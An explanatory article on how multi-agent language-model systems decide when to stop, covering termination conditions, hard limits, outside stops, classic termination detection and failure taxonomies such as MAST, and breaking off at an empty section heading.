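# Termination failures and runaway loops in multi-agent language-model systems

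## How does a team of agents decide that it is finished?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works on a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, and uses each result to choose the next step. Since about 2023, developers have also combined agents into teams, which researchers call multi-agent systems, whose members divide a task and exchange messages. These teams often stop at the wrong moment. In a *late stop*, the run continues after the work is done. In an *early stop*, it ends before the work is done. In a *runaway loop*, the team repeats itself and no effective limit ends the run. In an *outside stop*, a person or another system ends the run, whether or not the task is finished.

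A team of three agents, a planner, a coder and a reviewer, might be asked to add a date filter to a web shop's sales report. Each agent consists of a language model, written instructions for its role, a record of the conversation so far, and tools, such as a command that runs tests. The model only produces text. An ordinary program, the *harness*, sends the model its instructions and the record and reads its output. If the output contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

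The harness first calls the planner, which writes a short plan and sends the coding to the coder. The planner is the team's *orchestrator* because it assigns work and collects results; in other teams the orchestrator is a few lines of code that call the agents in a fixed order. The coder opens the source file, edits it, runs the tests and reports that the filter works. The reviewer reads the change and asks for a fix because an empty date crashes the report. The coder fixes this, the reviewer approves, and the planner reports back to the shop owner. The full record of these messages, tool calls and results is the run's *trace*.

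A *turn* is usually one call to the model plus the tool calls it triggers. In the documentation for its agent-building kit, Anthropic counts four turns in a bug fix much like the coder's: the model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, and finally writes a reply with no tool call. Other developers use the word differently, which matters when setting a limit in turns. Anthropic's limit counts only turns that use a tool. In a group chat built with Agent Framework, Microsoft's current toolkit for agent teams, a turn is one agent's whole contribution.

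For a single agent, the end of a run is easy to define. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the guide to its Agents SDK (ready-made harness code), defines the final output as text of the expected type, returned without a tool request. The loop ends when the model produces it. This rule depends only on the form of the reply, so the run ends even if a coding agent writes that it will now run the tests but doesn't include a request to run them.

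In a team, that rule ends one agent's contribution but doesn't determine whether any agent should speak next. The developer has to supply a further rule, called a *termination condition*. AutoGen, an older framework that Microsoft has handed over to its user community, is a typical example. Microsoft's *Termination*, a chapter of AutoGen's guide, defines a termination condition as a function that receives the messages sent since the last check and returns either a stop message or nothing. In a group chat, the harness calls this function after each agent's reply. If the developer sets no condition, a team whose members speak in rotation will run indefinitely, according to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams*.

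### Four ways a run can end

A run can end when a model emits an agreed closing phrase, a designated checker approves the work, the harness reaches a hard limit, or someone outside the system stops it.

When a team uses a closing phrase, whichever agent is speaking decides when to stop, based only on the conversation it can see. AutoGen's examples use the word "TERMINATE", and the harness searches each message for that string. A model may never write the word, or may write it while work remains. The search also ignores meaning, so a message such as "I will write TERMINATE once the tests pass" would end the run. The phrase does nothing unless the harness has a rule that looks for it. In one of Microsoft's sample runs, a writer agent and a critic agent compose a haiku about the weather in Paris, and the critic has instructions to answer "APPROVE" when the writer has dealt with its feedback.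 The critic does so, but the developer had set only a cap on the number of messages, so the run stops late. The harness calls the writer again, and the writer produces a paragraph of thanks and an offer of further help. In the sample conversation in Microsoft's newer Agent Framework guide, the copywriter also replies after the reviewer has approved its slogan, giving thanks and repeating the slogan.

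A designated checker, like the reviewer in the web-shop team, is an improvement because one agent has the job of judging the work, using the conversation and whatever it can inspect or run itself. AutoGen lets a developer give the critic an "approve" tool and end the run when the critic calls it, which removes the ambiguity of searching messages for a word. Such searches are still common. Microsoft's Agent Framework guide includes a sample rule that ends the chat when the reviewer's last message contains "approve", in capitals or not, so "I cannot approve this" would also end it.

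The checker can also be wrong. In the haiku run, the critic sent the first poem back because its opening line, "Gentle rain whispers", supposedly had four syllables. It has five, so the team spent its next messages fixing a correct poem. Without another limit, a stricter critic could keep such a team revising for a long time, while a laxer one would accept the first draft. The orchestrator can serve as the checker too. In another of the Agent Framework samples, the orchestrator is a model instructed to finish only after both other agents "have contributed meaningfully", a standard the model may apply differently on each call. The developer of the sample added a cap of four messages, with the comment "just in case".

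That cap is a *hard limit*, a ceiling on turns, time, tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill model use) or money that the harness enforces regardless of what the models write. The harness needs only a counter or a clock, so hard limits are dependable, but they use no information about the task. In the haiku example the cap was three messages. AutoGen counts the user's request as one of them, so the run ended after one poem and one critique, before the writer could respond. Defaults vary widely. AutoGen's rotating team has no turn limit by default, while its Magentic-One team, in which a model-driven orchestrator plans the work, stops after 20 turns. Some counters depend on the agents, such as AutoGen's token limit, which works only if the agents report their token use in their messages.

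The harness determines what output is still available after a run hits a hard limit. OpenAI's SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer complains that the error left no way to retrieve the final output or the last tool result, though the agent seemed to have completed some of the work. The SDK's guide now describes a handler that returns a prepared answer instead, such as a request to narrow the question.

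*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists similar limits in two other widely used frameworks: a recursion limit in LangGraph, which represents a run as a graph of steps, and a maximum number of iterations in CrewAI, which organises agents by role. The paper also makes the distinction central to this comparison, between an exit and a deterministic bound. A loop that ends when the model stops asking for tools has an exit but no deterministic bound, because the model's output controls the exit. The same is true of loops that end on a closing phrase or a model's approval. A hard limit is a bound only if it covers the loop in question, and in real code it sometimes does not. In Agent Framework, if a developer writes a custom orchestrator, the framework ignores the round limit and termination condition set in the usual place, so the developer must set them again on the orchestrator.

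The last way is an outside stop. A person or a monitoring program ends the run, often because of information that appears nowhere in the team's conversation, such as a rising bill, a changed plan or damage to a live system. AutoGen treats such a stop as one more termination condition, ExternalTermination, which Microsoft recommends for "Stop" buttons. A program outside the run switches it on, and the harness detects this at its next check, when it also looks for a closing phrase or counts messages. The harness checks only after an agent has completed its reply, so if the shop owner presses the button while the coder is editing files and running commands, the coder finishes all of that first.

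AutoGen also lets developers combine these conditions with "or", so that the button, the phrase or the cap can each end the run, or with "and", so that the run ends only when all the conditions are met. With "and", pressing the button does not stop the run until the other conditions are also met.

AutoGen has a separate cancellation signal that halts a team immediately, but Microsoft warns that it can leave the team in an inconsistent state. AutoGen's pause function does nothing unless each agent's developer has written code for it. *Chapter 11* from CloudWeGo, an open-source project from ByteDance, describes stopping immediately, at the end of the current turn, or at the next safe point, such as between two tool calls. In AG2, a framework that grew out of AutoGen, a person can end a chat by typing "exit", but only when the harness prompts for input.

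Stopping a team also requires reaching every member. *Cancel While Member Runs*, an example from Agno, another agent framework, cancels a team while a member is working for the orchestrator. It then looks up the status of the team's run and the member's run separately, because Agno stores them as two records. All these mechanisms act on the harness. Different experiments are needed to test whether a model obeys a stop that reaches it as a message.

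### Why finishing is harder for a team than for one agent

A single agent has one record and one loop, so the harness that runs the loop has all the information it needs to detect the end. In a team whose members work at the same time, no member can see the state of the whole team. For example, the coder's record shows that the coder has nothing left to do, but not whether the reviewer is about to send the work back.

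Computer scientists studied this problem in distributed programs long before language models, and they call it termination detection. Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten gave a classic solution in their 1980 paper *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations*. Under the standard condition, a team has terminated when every agent is idle and no message is in transit. If only a message can set an idle agent to work, this state is permanent, because idle agents send no messages.

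Three moments in the work on the date filter show how easily a harness can miss it.

| Moment | Planner | Coder | Reviewer | On its way | *A* + *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | idle, awaits a report | idle, has sent its change | reads the change | nothing | 1 |
| 2 | idle | idle | idle, has just sent a request for a fix | the request, to the coder | 1 |
| 3 | idle | works on the fix | idle | nothing | 1 |

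A harness might ask the agents one at a time whether they are idle, starting with the coder at moment 1, then the planner at moment 2 and the reviewer at moment 3. All three can truthfully answer yes even though the coder is working again by moment 3. Asking all the agents at once does not solve the problem. In this example, all three are idle at moment 2, but the task is unfinished because nobody has read a message that contains the remaining work.

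Dijkstra and Scholten's method detects termination without any agent needing a view of the others. Agents send a receipt for every message, but they delay some receipts. An agent that was idle when a message arrived delays the receipt for that message until it is idle again and has receipts for everything it sent. It returns receipts for any other messages that arrive in the meantime at once. The planner starts the work by sending the coder its assignment, so the coder delays its receipt to the planner, and the reviewer delays its receipt to the coder for the change. At moment 2 the reviewer has sent a request and has no receipt for it, so it cannot send its receipt to the coder, and the coder cannot send its receipt to the planner. The planner can conclude that the whole team has terminated only when it is idle and has receipts for everything it sent.

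Agent frameworks mostly avoid the problem by letting one agent speak at a time. In a group chat, the harness checks the termination condition between replies, when no other member is working. This protection is lost when members run in parallel, which Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) lists among the framework's stable patterns. AutoGen has a check close to the classic termination condition. In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._base_group_chat*, a background task waits until the part of the program that carries messages is idle, then posts a notice that the chat has stopped. This is simple because a single program handles all the messages. Agents on separate machines, under separate harnesses, would need something like the message receipts.

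Language-model teams also do not fully fit the theory's assumptions. A coder that has started an hour-long test in the background is idle in that nobody is calling its model, but the test result will wake it, so the detector has to count the test as a working process too. A team that speaks in rotation never becomes idle, because the harness answers each reply by calling the next agent, and a model that is called nearly always writes something, even if it is only a thank-you.

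Silence also doesn't prove that the task is complete. If the planner is waiting for the reviewer's verdict, the reviewer for a new version from the coder, and the coder for a clarification it never requested from the planner, then every agent is idle and no message is in transit. A perfect detector would report that the team has terminated, even though the sales report still has no date filter.

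## What did the failure taxonomies of 2025 find about stopping?

The main source on how often real teams make these mistakes is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by reading the traces of existing agent teams and sorting what went wrong. They began from the poor results that such teams get on standard test tasks. Six teams, tested on five different sets of tasks, failed between 41% and 87% of the time. ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a small software company, produced a correct program for only a third of a set of familiar jobs such as Tic-Tac-Toe, chess and Sudoku.

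### How the researchers arrived at their labels

Six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks without a prior list of failure types. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which readers note what they see, compare each new note with earlier ones, and stop when further material yields nothing new. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this because the traces in the study averaged over 15,000 lines.

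Of the five teams, ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote small programs, with MetaGPT's agents arranged like an assembly line. HyperAgent repaired bugs in real software, using a planner to direct agents that searched, edited and ran code. In AppWorld, a supervisor passed requests to agents that each handled one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. Agents built with AG2 solved school mathematics problems.

Three annotators then tested whether the labels meant the same thing to different people. Each of them read the same five traces alone and decided, for every failure mode, whether it occurred in the trace. Raw agreement would flatter them, because most modes are absent from most traces and two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

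κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "yes". If two annotators each answer "yes" 15% of the time, they would agree by chance on about 74.5% of decisions (0.15² + 0.85²). If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is about 0.76. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

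The first round gave a kappa of 0.24, too low for the labels to be reliable. The annotators revised the labels, splitting, merging, adding and deleting some, until they agreed about all five traces. They then reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five, which gives the reported average of 0.88. They also tested the finished labels on two new teams, where kappa was 0.79. Magentic-One answered research questions on the web, and OpenManus, an open-source team inspired by the commercial agent Manus, answered exam questions.

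These scores are good, but the annotators who reached 0.92 had just spent hours agreeing on the definitions, and the 0.88 is based on ten traces. The scores are evidence that people can apply the labels consistently after training. They do not show how well a developer would do with only the written definitions, and the first-round score of 0.24, on cruder definitions, is a reason for caution.

Reading thousands of lines by hand does not scale, so the researchers used OpenAI's o1 to label the failures. Given only the definitions, it reached a kappa of 0.58 against the human labels. Adding worked examples raised the kappa to 0.77, with a recall of 0.77 (it found 77% of the labels that the humans had assigned) and a precision of 0.83 (83% of the labels it assigned were right).

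Even that figure is uncertain, because the researchers scored the model on the five traces of the third round, which contained few failures. The reported recall of 0.77 and precision of 0.83 are consistent with thirteen human labels, of which the model found ten while adding two wrong ones (10/13 and 10/12). With so few labels, the true recall could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. A test this small also cannot show whether the model detects stopping failures better or worse than other failures.

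Other work from the same year bears on how far to trust such labels. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a harder task, finding and locating the errors in 148 traces that people had annotated. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. MAST's annotator only has to decide whether a mode occurs somewhere in the trace, which probably explains much of the gap. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) gives some reason to trust totals more than single labels. It compares three automatic methods for naming the agent responsible for a failed run. They were less reliable on individual runs than in aggregate, and on one group of systems all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. However, adding up many labels helps only when the mistakes are scattered. A model that regularly overlooks early stops will undercount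 them however many traces it labels.

With o1 as annotator, the researchers could enlarge the collection from a little over 200 traces in April 2025 to more than 1,600 in the later conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (1,642 in the October 2025 text). The larger collection covers all seven frameworks. Almost all the MAST percentages that other writers quote are therefore based on a model's labels, with human reading as a check.

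### Which of the fourteen failure modes concern stopping

MAST has fourteen failure modes in three groups. The table gives them with their shares of all labels in the April version.

| Group | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Disobey task specification | Agents ignore a requirement of the task | 10.98% |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its role | 0.50% |
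| | Step repetition | Agents redo steps they have finished | 17.14% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses earlier context | 3.33% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise that the run should end | 9.82% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue unexpectedly starts again | 2.33% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on a wrong assumption | 11.65% |
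| | Task derailment | The team drifts from its task | 7.15% |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something others need | 1.66% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another told it | 0.17% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what it reasoned | 13.98% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is done | 7.82% |
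| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 6.82% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check reaches the wrong verdict | 6.66% |

Step repetition means needlessly redoing a step the team has already completed. In the web-shop team, the coder would add the date filter, see the tests pass, and some messages later open the same file to add the filter again. This can happen long before the team should stop, so a repeated step is not always a late stop. It is still relevant to stopping because a team that keeps redoing finished work gets no closer to the end of its task.

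Unawareness of termination conditions is late stopping in the strict sense. The agents do not recognise the criteria that should end their exchange, so they carry on. Microsoft's haiku writer did this on a small scale.

Premature termination occurs when the team ends its exchange before its members have passed on the necessary information or met the goal. For example, the planner might tell the shop owner that the filter works before the reviewer has looked at it.

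These labels are harder to tell apart in real traces than their definitions suggest. In one AppWorld run that Cemri and colleagues discuss, the supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an e-mail address and a password, but the documentation the agent opened gave the username as the account's phone number. The agent tried the e-mail address anyway, got an "Invalid credentials" error and asked the supervisor for the right username and password without mentioning the phone number. The supervisor did not ask what was wrong, the failed logins repeated, and the task failed. They use this run as their example of information withholding because this omission caused the repeated attempts, but someone who looked only at the attempts could reasonably have called it step repetition.

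In the October version, step repetition has a share of 15.7%, unawareness of termination conditions 12.4% and premature termination 6.2%. Their combined share is 34.3%, compared with 34.8% in April, even though the collection grew about eightfold. Unawareness gained about 2.5 points, and the other two modes lost between one and two points each.

The fourteen shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of labelled failures, not the proportion of runs in which a team failed to stop properly. Converting a share into a proportion of runs requires the average number of labels per trace. A mode with a 15.7% share would occur in about 31% of traces if they carried two labels on average, and in about 63% if they carried four. The annotator records only whether a mode is present, so a team that redid a step once counts the same as a team that redid it two hundred times. Because the shares must total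 100%, a framework that stopped making verification errors would also show a higher share of repetition, even if its agents repeated themselves as often as before.

### How much counts as an early stop

In the October figures, step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions are together about four and a half times as common as premature termination. That ratio depends on how MAST divides failures into categories, so it isn't enough to show that agent teams mostly err by going on too long.

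ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed every round of ChatDev's own review but accepted invalid moves. The verifier had checked whether the code compiled and contained comments, but had not tested it against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues classify this as incomplete verification, but it was also an early stop in the ordinary sense, because lax checking let the run end before the task was done. In April the two verification modes had a combined share of 13.48%. If all those failures were early stops, early stops would have made up 21.3% of labels instead of 7.8%, not far below the 27% for repetition and unawareness. Some verification failures probably don't end a run, so the true figure lies somewhere between, but it can't be determined from MAST's labels.

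Cemri and colleagues also deliberately left inefficiency out of MAST, to concentrate on whether teams get the task right. In one AppWorld run, the supervisor needed the first ten songs of a playlist, and it and the Spotify agent spent ten rounds fetching them one at a time, though the agent could have fetched all ten in a single request. Each round fetched a new song, so no step was repeated, and the waste does not appear in the taxonomy's counts. Cemri and colleagues say that such detours can multiply cost and running time by ten or more. A team that keeps chatting after delivering a correct answer is a borderline case of the same inefficiency, so much of the expense of late stopping may fall outside MAST.

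An appendix to the October version compares successful and failed runs, and unawareness of termination conditions appeared almost only in the failed ones. This could mean that continuing past the end of a task damages the result, for instance when an agent edits code that already worked. It could equally mean that agents that have lost track of the task fail at everything, including recognising the end. The comparison includes too few runs to tell which explanation is right.

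### Late and early stops in the same runs

Cemri and colleagues also measured how the failure modes correlate across traces. Step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions have a correlation of 0.55, one of the stronger links in a set where most are weak. This is unsurprising, since a team that doesn't know it has finished has little left to do except repeat completed work.

The correlation between unawareness and premature termination is 0.25. This is modest, but because it is positive, the two labels occur together in more runs than chance would produce. If stopping were a single scale, from teams that never finish to teams that finish too soon, a run could have only one of these faults and the correlation would be negative.

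One run could receive both labels. Suppose the coder keeps rerunning a test that has already passed until the team reaches its cap of 20 turns and the harness ends the run. The coder did not recognise that its part was finished, and the run ended before the reviewer saw the change. Raising the cap would allow more reruns of the same test, and lowering it would end the run sooner, still without a review.

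The positive correlation does not rule out a trade-off between late and early stopping within any one team, because the figure pools teams of very different quality. For example, a weak team might stop late in 60% of runs, early in 60% and both in 30%, while the figures for a strong team are 10%, 10% and none. Within each team, the two faults occur together less often than they would by chance, so they are negatively correlated. But if equal numbers of runs from both teams are pooled, 35% show each fault and 15% show both, compared with about 12% expected by chance. The correlation becomes positive because the weak team has more of both faults. The researchers also warn that an automated annotator may confuse failure modes with similar symptoms. If it gave both labels to any run with a confused ending, that would also raise the correlation.

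Late and early stops are best treated as separate faults that can occur in one run, so a developer who fixes one cannot assume that the other will get better or worse. A separate matrix for MAST's three groups is consistent with this. It shows a correlation of only 0.17 between specification issues, which include both late-running modes, and verification failures, which include early stops.

### Differences between the frameworks

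Stopping failures vary by system. The most conspicuous are premature termination in AppWorld, step repetition in OpenManus, and both step repetition and incorrect verification in HyperAgent. Cemri and colleagues tentatively attribute AppWorld's problem to its star structure, in which each service agent talks only to a central supervisor. This may make it hard for any one agent to see when the whole task is complete, and the supervisor must infer it from separate reports.

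This is plausible, and it fits the difficulty of detecting termination in any system whose members each see only a part, but the study doesn't test it. Magentic-One is also a star and would be the natural comparison, but the researchers ran it on different tasks. AppWorld's tasks involve several services and are among the hardest in the study, with a failure rate of 87%, so the structure of the team and the difficulty of its work changed together. Cemri and colleagues say that the counts are not comparable between frameworks. Their chart can show how failures are distributed within one framework, which is still useful to its developer. Anyone working on HyperAgent, for example, would do well to look at repeated steps first.

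The models differ less than the tasks. Most of the traces come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2024 and early 2025. About 400 of the 1,642 come from two open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's CodeLlama, and these traces often show repetition and unawareness. They may account for part of the rise in the share of unawareness between April and October, although the share of repetition fell over the same period. The overall shares depend on this particular mixture of models, and later data would be needed to tell whether later models make the same mistakes.

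All seven teams also work in one place under an orchestrator or common program, which not every team does. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents with private contexts, has no counterpart to step repetition because it treats that mode as presupposing a shared process.

### Where other taxonomies place looping

MAST classifies step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions as specification failures, which it traces to decisions the developer made before the run. Cemri and colleagues attribute repeated steps to rigid turn configurations, such as a fixed speaking order. They also argue that better models alone will not eliminate the failures in their taxonomy, citing changes to ChatDev's design that raised its success rate with the same model.

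Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, classes the same behaviour differently, as a reasoning failure, meaning an error that arises inside the model even when the instructions are correct. Vinay, who works at Microsoft Security Research but writes in a personal capacity, lists fifteen failure modes that developers tend to miss before release. One of them, "multi-step planning collapse & looping", covers models that stall, skip steps or repeat work indefinitely, and Vinay cites MAST's step repetition for this pattern. In Vinay's account, loops begin when a task needs more steps than the model can reliably reason through.

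Vinay notes in the same passage that looping produces no failure signal of its own. The agent doesn't contradict itself or crash, so the developer learns of the loop only through a timeout or an unexplained standstill. The list has no entry for early stops, unless skipped steps count. It synthesizes published work without new measurements, so it is not independent evidence that looping is common. Vinay classes loops as a fault of the model's reasoning but sums up all fifteen modes as failures of systems, not models, which is close to MAST's position.

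The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, classified loops in a third way. Its guidance, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), was written with government support for organisations that run several agents under their own control. It names six failure modes, none of them about stopping. The summary lists "conversational loops" as one form of inter-agent communication failure, beside misinterpretation and lost information, but the fuller discussion in the body is about misunderstanding. In its example, a power-grid agent reports a substation as "stable", meaning only that it is out of immediate danger. A public-relations agent takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to resume normal power use, which causes a second blackout.

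These three placements imply different repairs. If loops come from the design, the developer should change when each agent speaks and the rule for ending the run. If they come from the model's reasoning, a stronger model or shorter tasks should help, and if they come from communication, agents need clearer messages. The AppWorld login run would support any of the three, because the phone agent left out a fact, both agents reasoned poorly about the error, and nothing in the design stopped them from trying again. Of the three publications, only MAST counts failures in traces, but the traces record what the agents did, so the researchers relied partly on judgement to assign a cause to each mode.

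*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduces Who&When, a dataset that labels each failed run with the agent responsible and the decisive step, where the run went wrong, rather than with a type of failure. This works well for early stops, since the decisive step is usually the message in which an agent declared the work finished. Loops are hard to label this way because if a coder and a reviewer exchange the same two messages forty times, no single repetition looks like the decisive step, and the fault may lie with the harness, which is not an agent.

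## Do newer models and deployed systems show the same failures?

Most of MAST's traces come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced several times. In 2026 researchers looked for failures in newer models, compared teams with single agents on the same tasks, and collected failures from public bug reports for deployed software. They again found systems that stopped too late or too early, but they classified and counted these failures in different ways, so most of their percentages cannot be compared directly with MAST's.

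### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

All of MAST's traces come from teams, so they can't show whether a single agent would have stopped at a better moment. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran one agent and four team designs on the same tasks in the same harness, OpenAI's Codex CLI. They used two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They capped each team at four agents and did not let subagents, the agents an orchestrator creates, create more agents. Without these limits, agents could keep creating new ones, and a turn limit on each agent would not stop them because every new agent would start with a fresh allowance.

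Yuan and colleagues wanted to know when it pays to hand part of a task to a subagent. They represent a run as a graph in which each step is a point. An arrow leads from step *i* to a later step *t* if removing step *i* from the record would make the action at step *t* clearly worse:

*Q*(action *t* | record without step *i*) < *Q*(action *t* | full record) − δ

Here *Q* is the expected quality of the outcome and δ is a small threshold. An arrow is a *bridge edge* if deleting it splits the graph into two unconnected parts. For example, the shop owner might also ask for a short announcement of the new date filter. A second agent can write it from one message describing the finished filter. The coder's edits and test runs depend on each other at many points, so two agents who divided them would each lack results they need.

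The four benchmarks differ in how easily their tasks can be divided. Terminal Bench 2.1 sets hard jobs at the command line, and NL2Repo Bench asks for a complete Python library from a written specification. Steps in these coding tasks depend heavily on each other, so there are few bridge edges. Deep Research Bench II, which asks for research reports, and AgentIF-OneDay, which sets everyday assistant tasks, are easier to divide. The table gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores out of 100. SAIGE, the design Yuan and colleagues propose, creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge. The other three team designs are earlier.

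| Benchmark | Single agent | TDAG | DynTaskMAS | Graph-of-Agents | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 76.7 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo Bench | 48.7 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 41.0 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II | 51.5 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 48.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | 53.6 | 59.9 | 65.9 | 52.7 | 71.8 |

The three earlier designs all scored below the single agent on the coding benchmarks, but two of them beat it on the other two benchmarks. The results with GPT-5.6 Luna were much the same.

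Yuan and colleagues sorted the dominant failures in DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs that scored well below each benchmark's average into three types. In the first, the agent misunderstands the task. In the second, which they call incomplete workflow and premature termination, the agent understands the task but stops before it has finished or checked the work. In the third, "local deadlock", agents or steps depend on each other in a circle, so the work cannot advance.

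On the two coding benchmarks, teams were much more prone to deadlock than single agents. On the research and everyday tasks, single agents stopped early more often than teams. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a single agent losing track of the tools it still has to use as the record grows. A team spreads the record over several agents, so each has less to keep track of.

This is the most direct evidence so far that teams and single agents tend to have different termination failures, but it is fairly thin. Yuan and colleagues describe the analysis as coarse-grained. They labelled only the worst runs of one model, so the comparison doesn't cover early stops in runs that scored better. The three types are also shares of one total, as in MAST. A single agent has no teammates to wait for, so it will seldom deadlock, and this raises the share of its failures that are early stops even if it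 stops early no more often than a team.

One of their examples shows how a team gets stuck. The task, from Terminal Bench, is to compile the video game Doom for a MIPS processor so that it runs inside a simulated machine. The correct compiler settings depend on the machine's memory layout, but the team divided the work without accounting for this, so the building agent chose its settings without the layout. The testing agent kept rebuilding and rerunning the program, waiting for a build that met a requirement nobody had passed on, while the building agent kept changing settings that weren't causing the problem.

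Both agents were busy throughout, so this "deadlock" is a loop. A detector that waits for every agent to be idle would never report it, and MAST's annotators might have labelled it step repetition or information withholding. Yuan and colleagues also describe another form of deadlock, in which an orchestrator divides a task at a boundary that doesn't exist and a subagent may wait for information that never arrives. This is closer to the case of the planner, reviewer and coder who each wait for another. Because the study uses "deadlock" for both forms, its deadlocks do not correspond to any single MAST mode.

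Raising SAIGE's limit from four agents to six lowered its score on AgentIF-OneDay from 71.8 to 64.0 and nearly doubled the input tokens, from 185 million to 352 million. When Yuan and colleagues also let subagents create their own subagents, up to three levels deep, the score fell to 56.8.

### Repetition in runs that succeed

Step repetition, MAST's largest stopping-related category, looks less like a fault when successful runs are examined too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to single agents that diagnose breakdowns in cloud software, using tasks from ITBench, an open-source benchmark of IT work. An agent receives the alerts, logs and measurements recorded during an incident and must name the component that caused it. The agents follow ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning about the next step and taking it.

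Step repetition was the most common failure in all three models that Jha and colleagues compared (Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B). They report high rates of repetition for Gemini 3 Flash "in both successful and failed traces (71% vs 59%)". Read in order, 71% is the rate for successful runs, but their previous comparison lists failed runs first, so the figures may be the other way round. Either way, more than half of the successful runs contained repeated steps. Jha and colleagues suggest that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem.

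Another of their findings fits poorly with that suggestion. About 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's tool calls duplicated earlier ones. An agent can have a good reason to fetch the same data again, such as testing a new hypothesis, but they found no evidence of this in their traces. In the vast majority of cases, the agent repeated a failed call without correcting it.

The two findings are based on different measures. MAST labels a whole trace as having step repetition, however often a step recurs in it, while identical tool calls are a narrower category. Repetition also doesn't always cause failure, since an agent can waste ten calls on a badly formed query and still find the faulty component. On this evidence, a developer who counts repeated steps will learn something about resource use but little about whether the answer is right.

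Incorrect verification, in which an agent checks its work and wrongly approves it, separated failed runs from successful ones much better. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. If such a check leads the agent to submit a wrong diagnosis, the run has in effect stopped early. Part of this gap comes from the definition, however, because a label that means "approved a wrong result" will naturally be more common among runs with wrong results.

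Jha and colleagues also saw early stops in the agents' plans. Both o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned their stated plans in more than half of cases, but only some of these were early stops. In those, the agent decided too soon that it had found the cause and skipped the remaining steps. In other cases, it had lost track of its earlier steps, or new evidence had made the plan obsolete.

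The amount of work each model did supports the same conclusion. A harness normally resends the record on every call, so the input token count roughly indicates how long an agent kept going.

| Model, as a ReAct agent | Input tokens per run | Score, success in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 230,000 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 779,000 | 22.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,021,000 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,376,000 | 88.6 |

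Gemini 3 Flash used by far the most tokens and was by far the most accurate. This suggests that a long run doesn't reliably indicate a failure to stop on open-ended investigations. But with only four models, we can't separate the effect of persistence from that of general ability, and a model can also use many tokens by requesting very large files.

The overall MAST percentages in this study are almost certainly MAST's own, although Jha and colleagues present them as prevalence rates across their own traces. The shares for step repetition, unawareness of termination conditions and premature termination match MAST's October 2025 figures to the decimal, which is very unlikely for different models on different tasks. The list also includes a share for ignoring another agent's input, an odd failure for agents that work alone. Anyone who quotes these percentages as confirmation of MAST would be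 counting the same data twice.

The figures for individual models do not have this problem, but they are raw counts, with 86 step repetitions for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. If each trace counts at most once, as in MAST, the count of 36 and the rates of 59% and 71% imply 51 to 61 traces for Gemini 3 Flash, while GPT-OSS-120B must have had at least 86. Part of the difference between the two counts would then come from the number of traces.

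*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint project on the same benchmark. Some of MAST's creators were members of the project, so it is not an independent check on either study.

Despite these problems, the per-model results show that agents can repeat themselves without being part of a team, which MAST could not show. Cemri and colleagues blamed repeated steps on a fixed speaking order, which a single agent doesn't have, but repetition was still the most common failure for these agents. A team's design may still make repetition worse.

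### Failures that developers report

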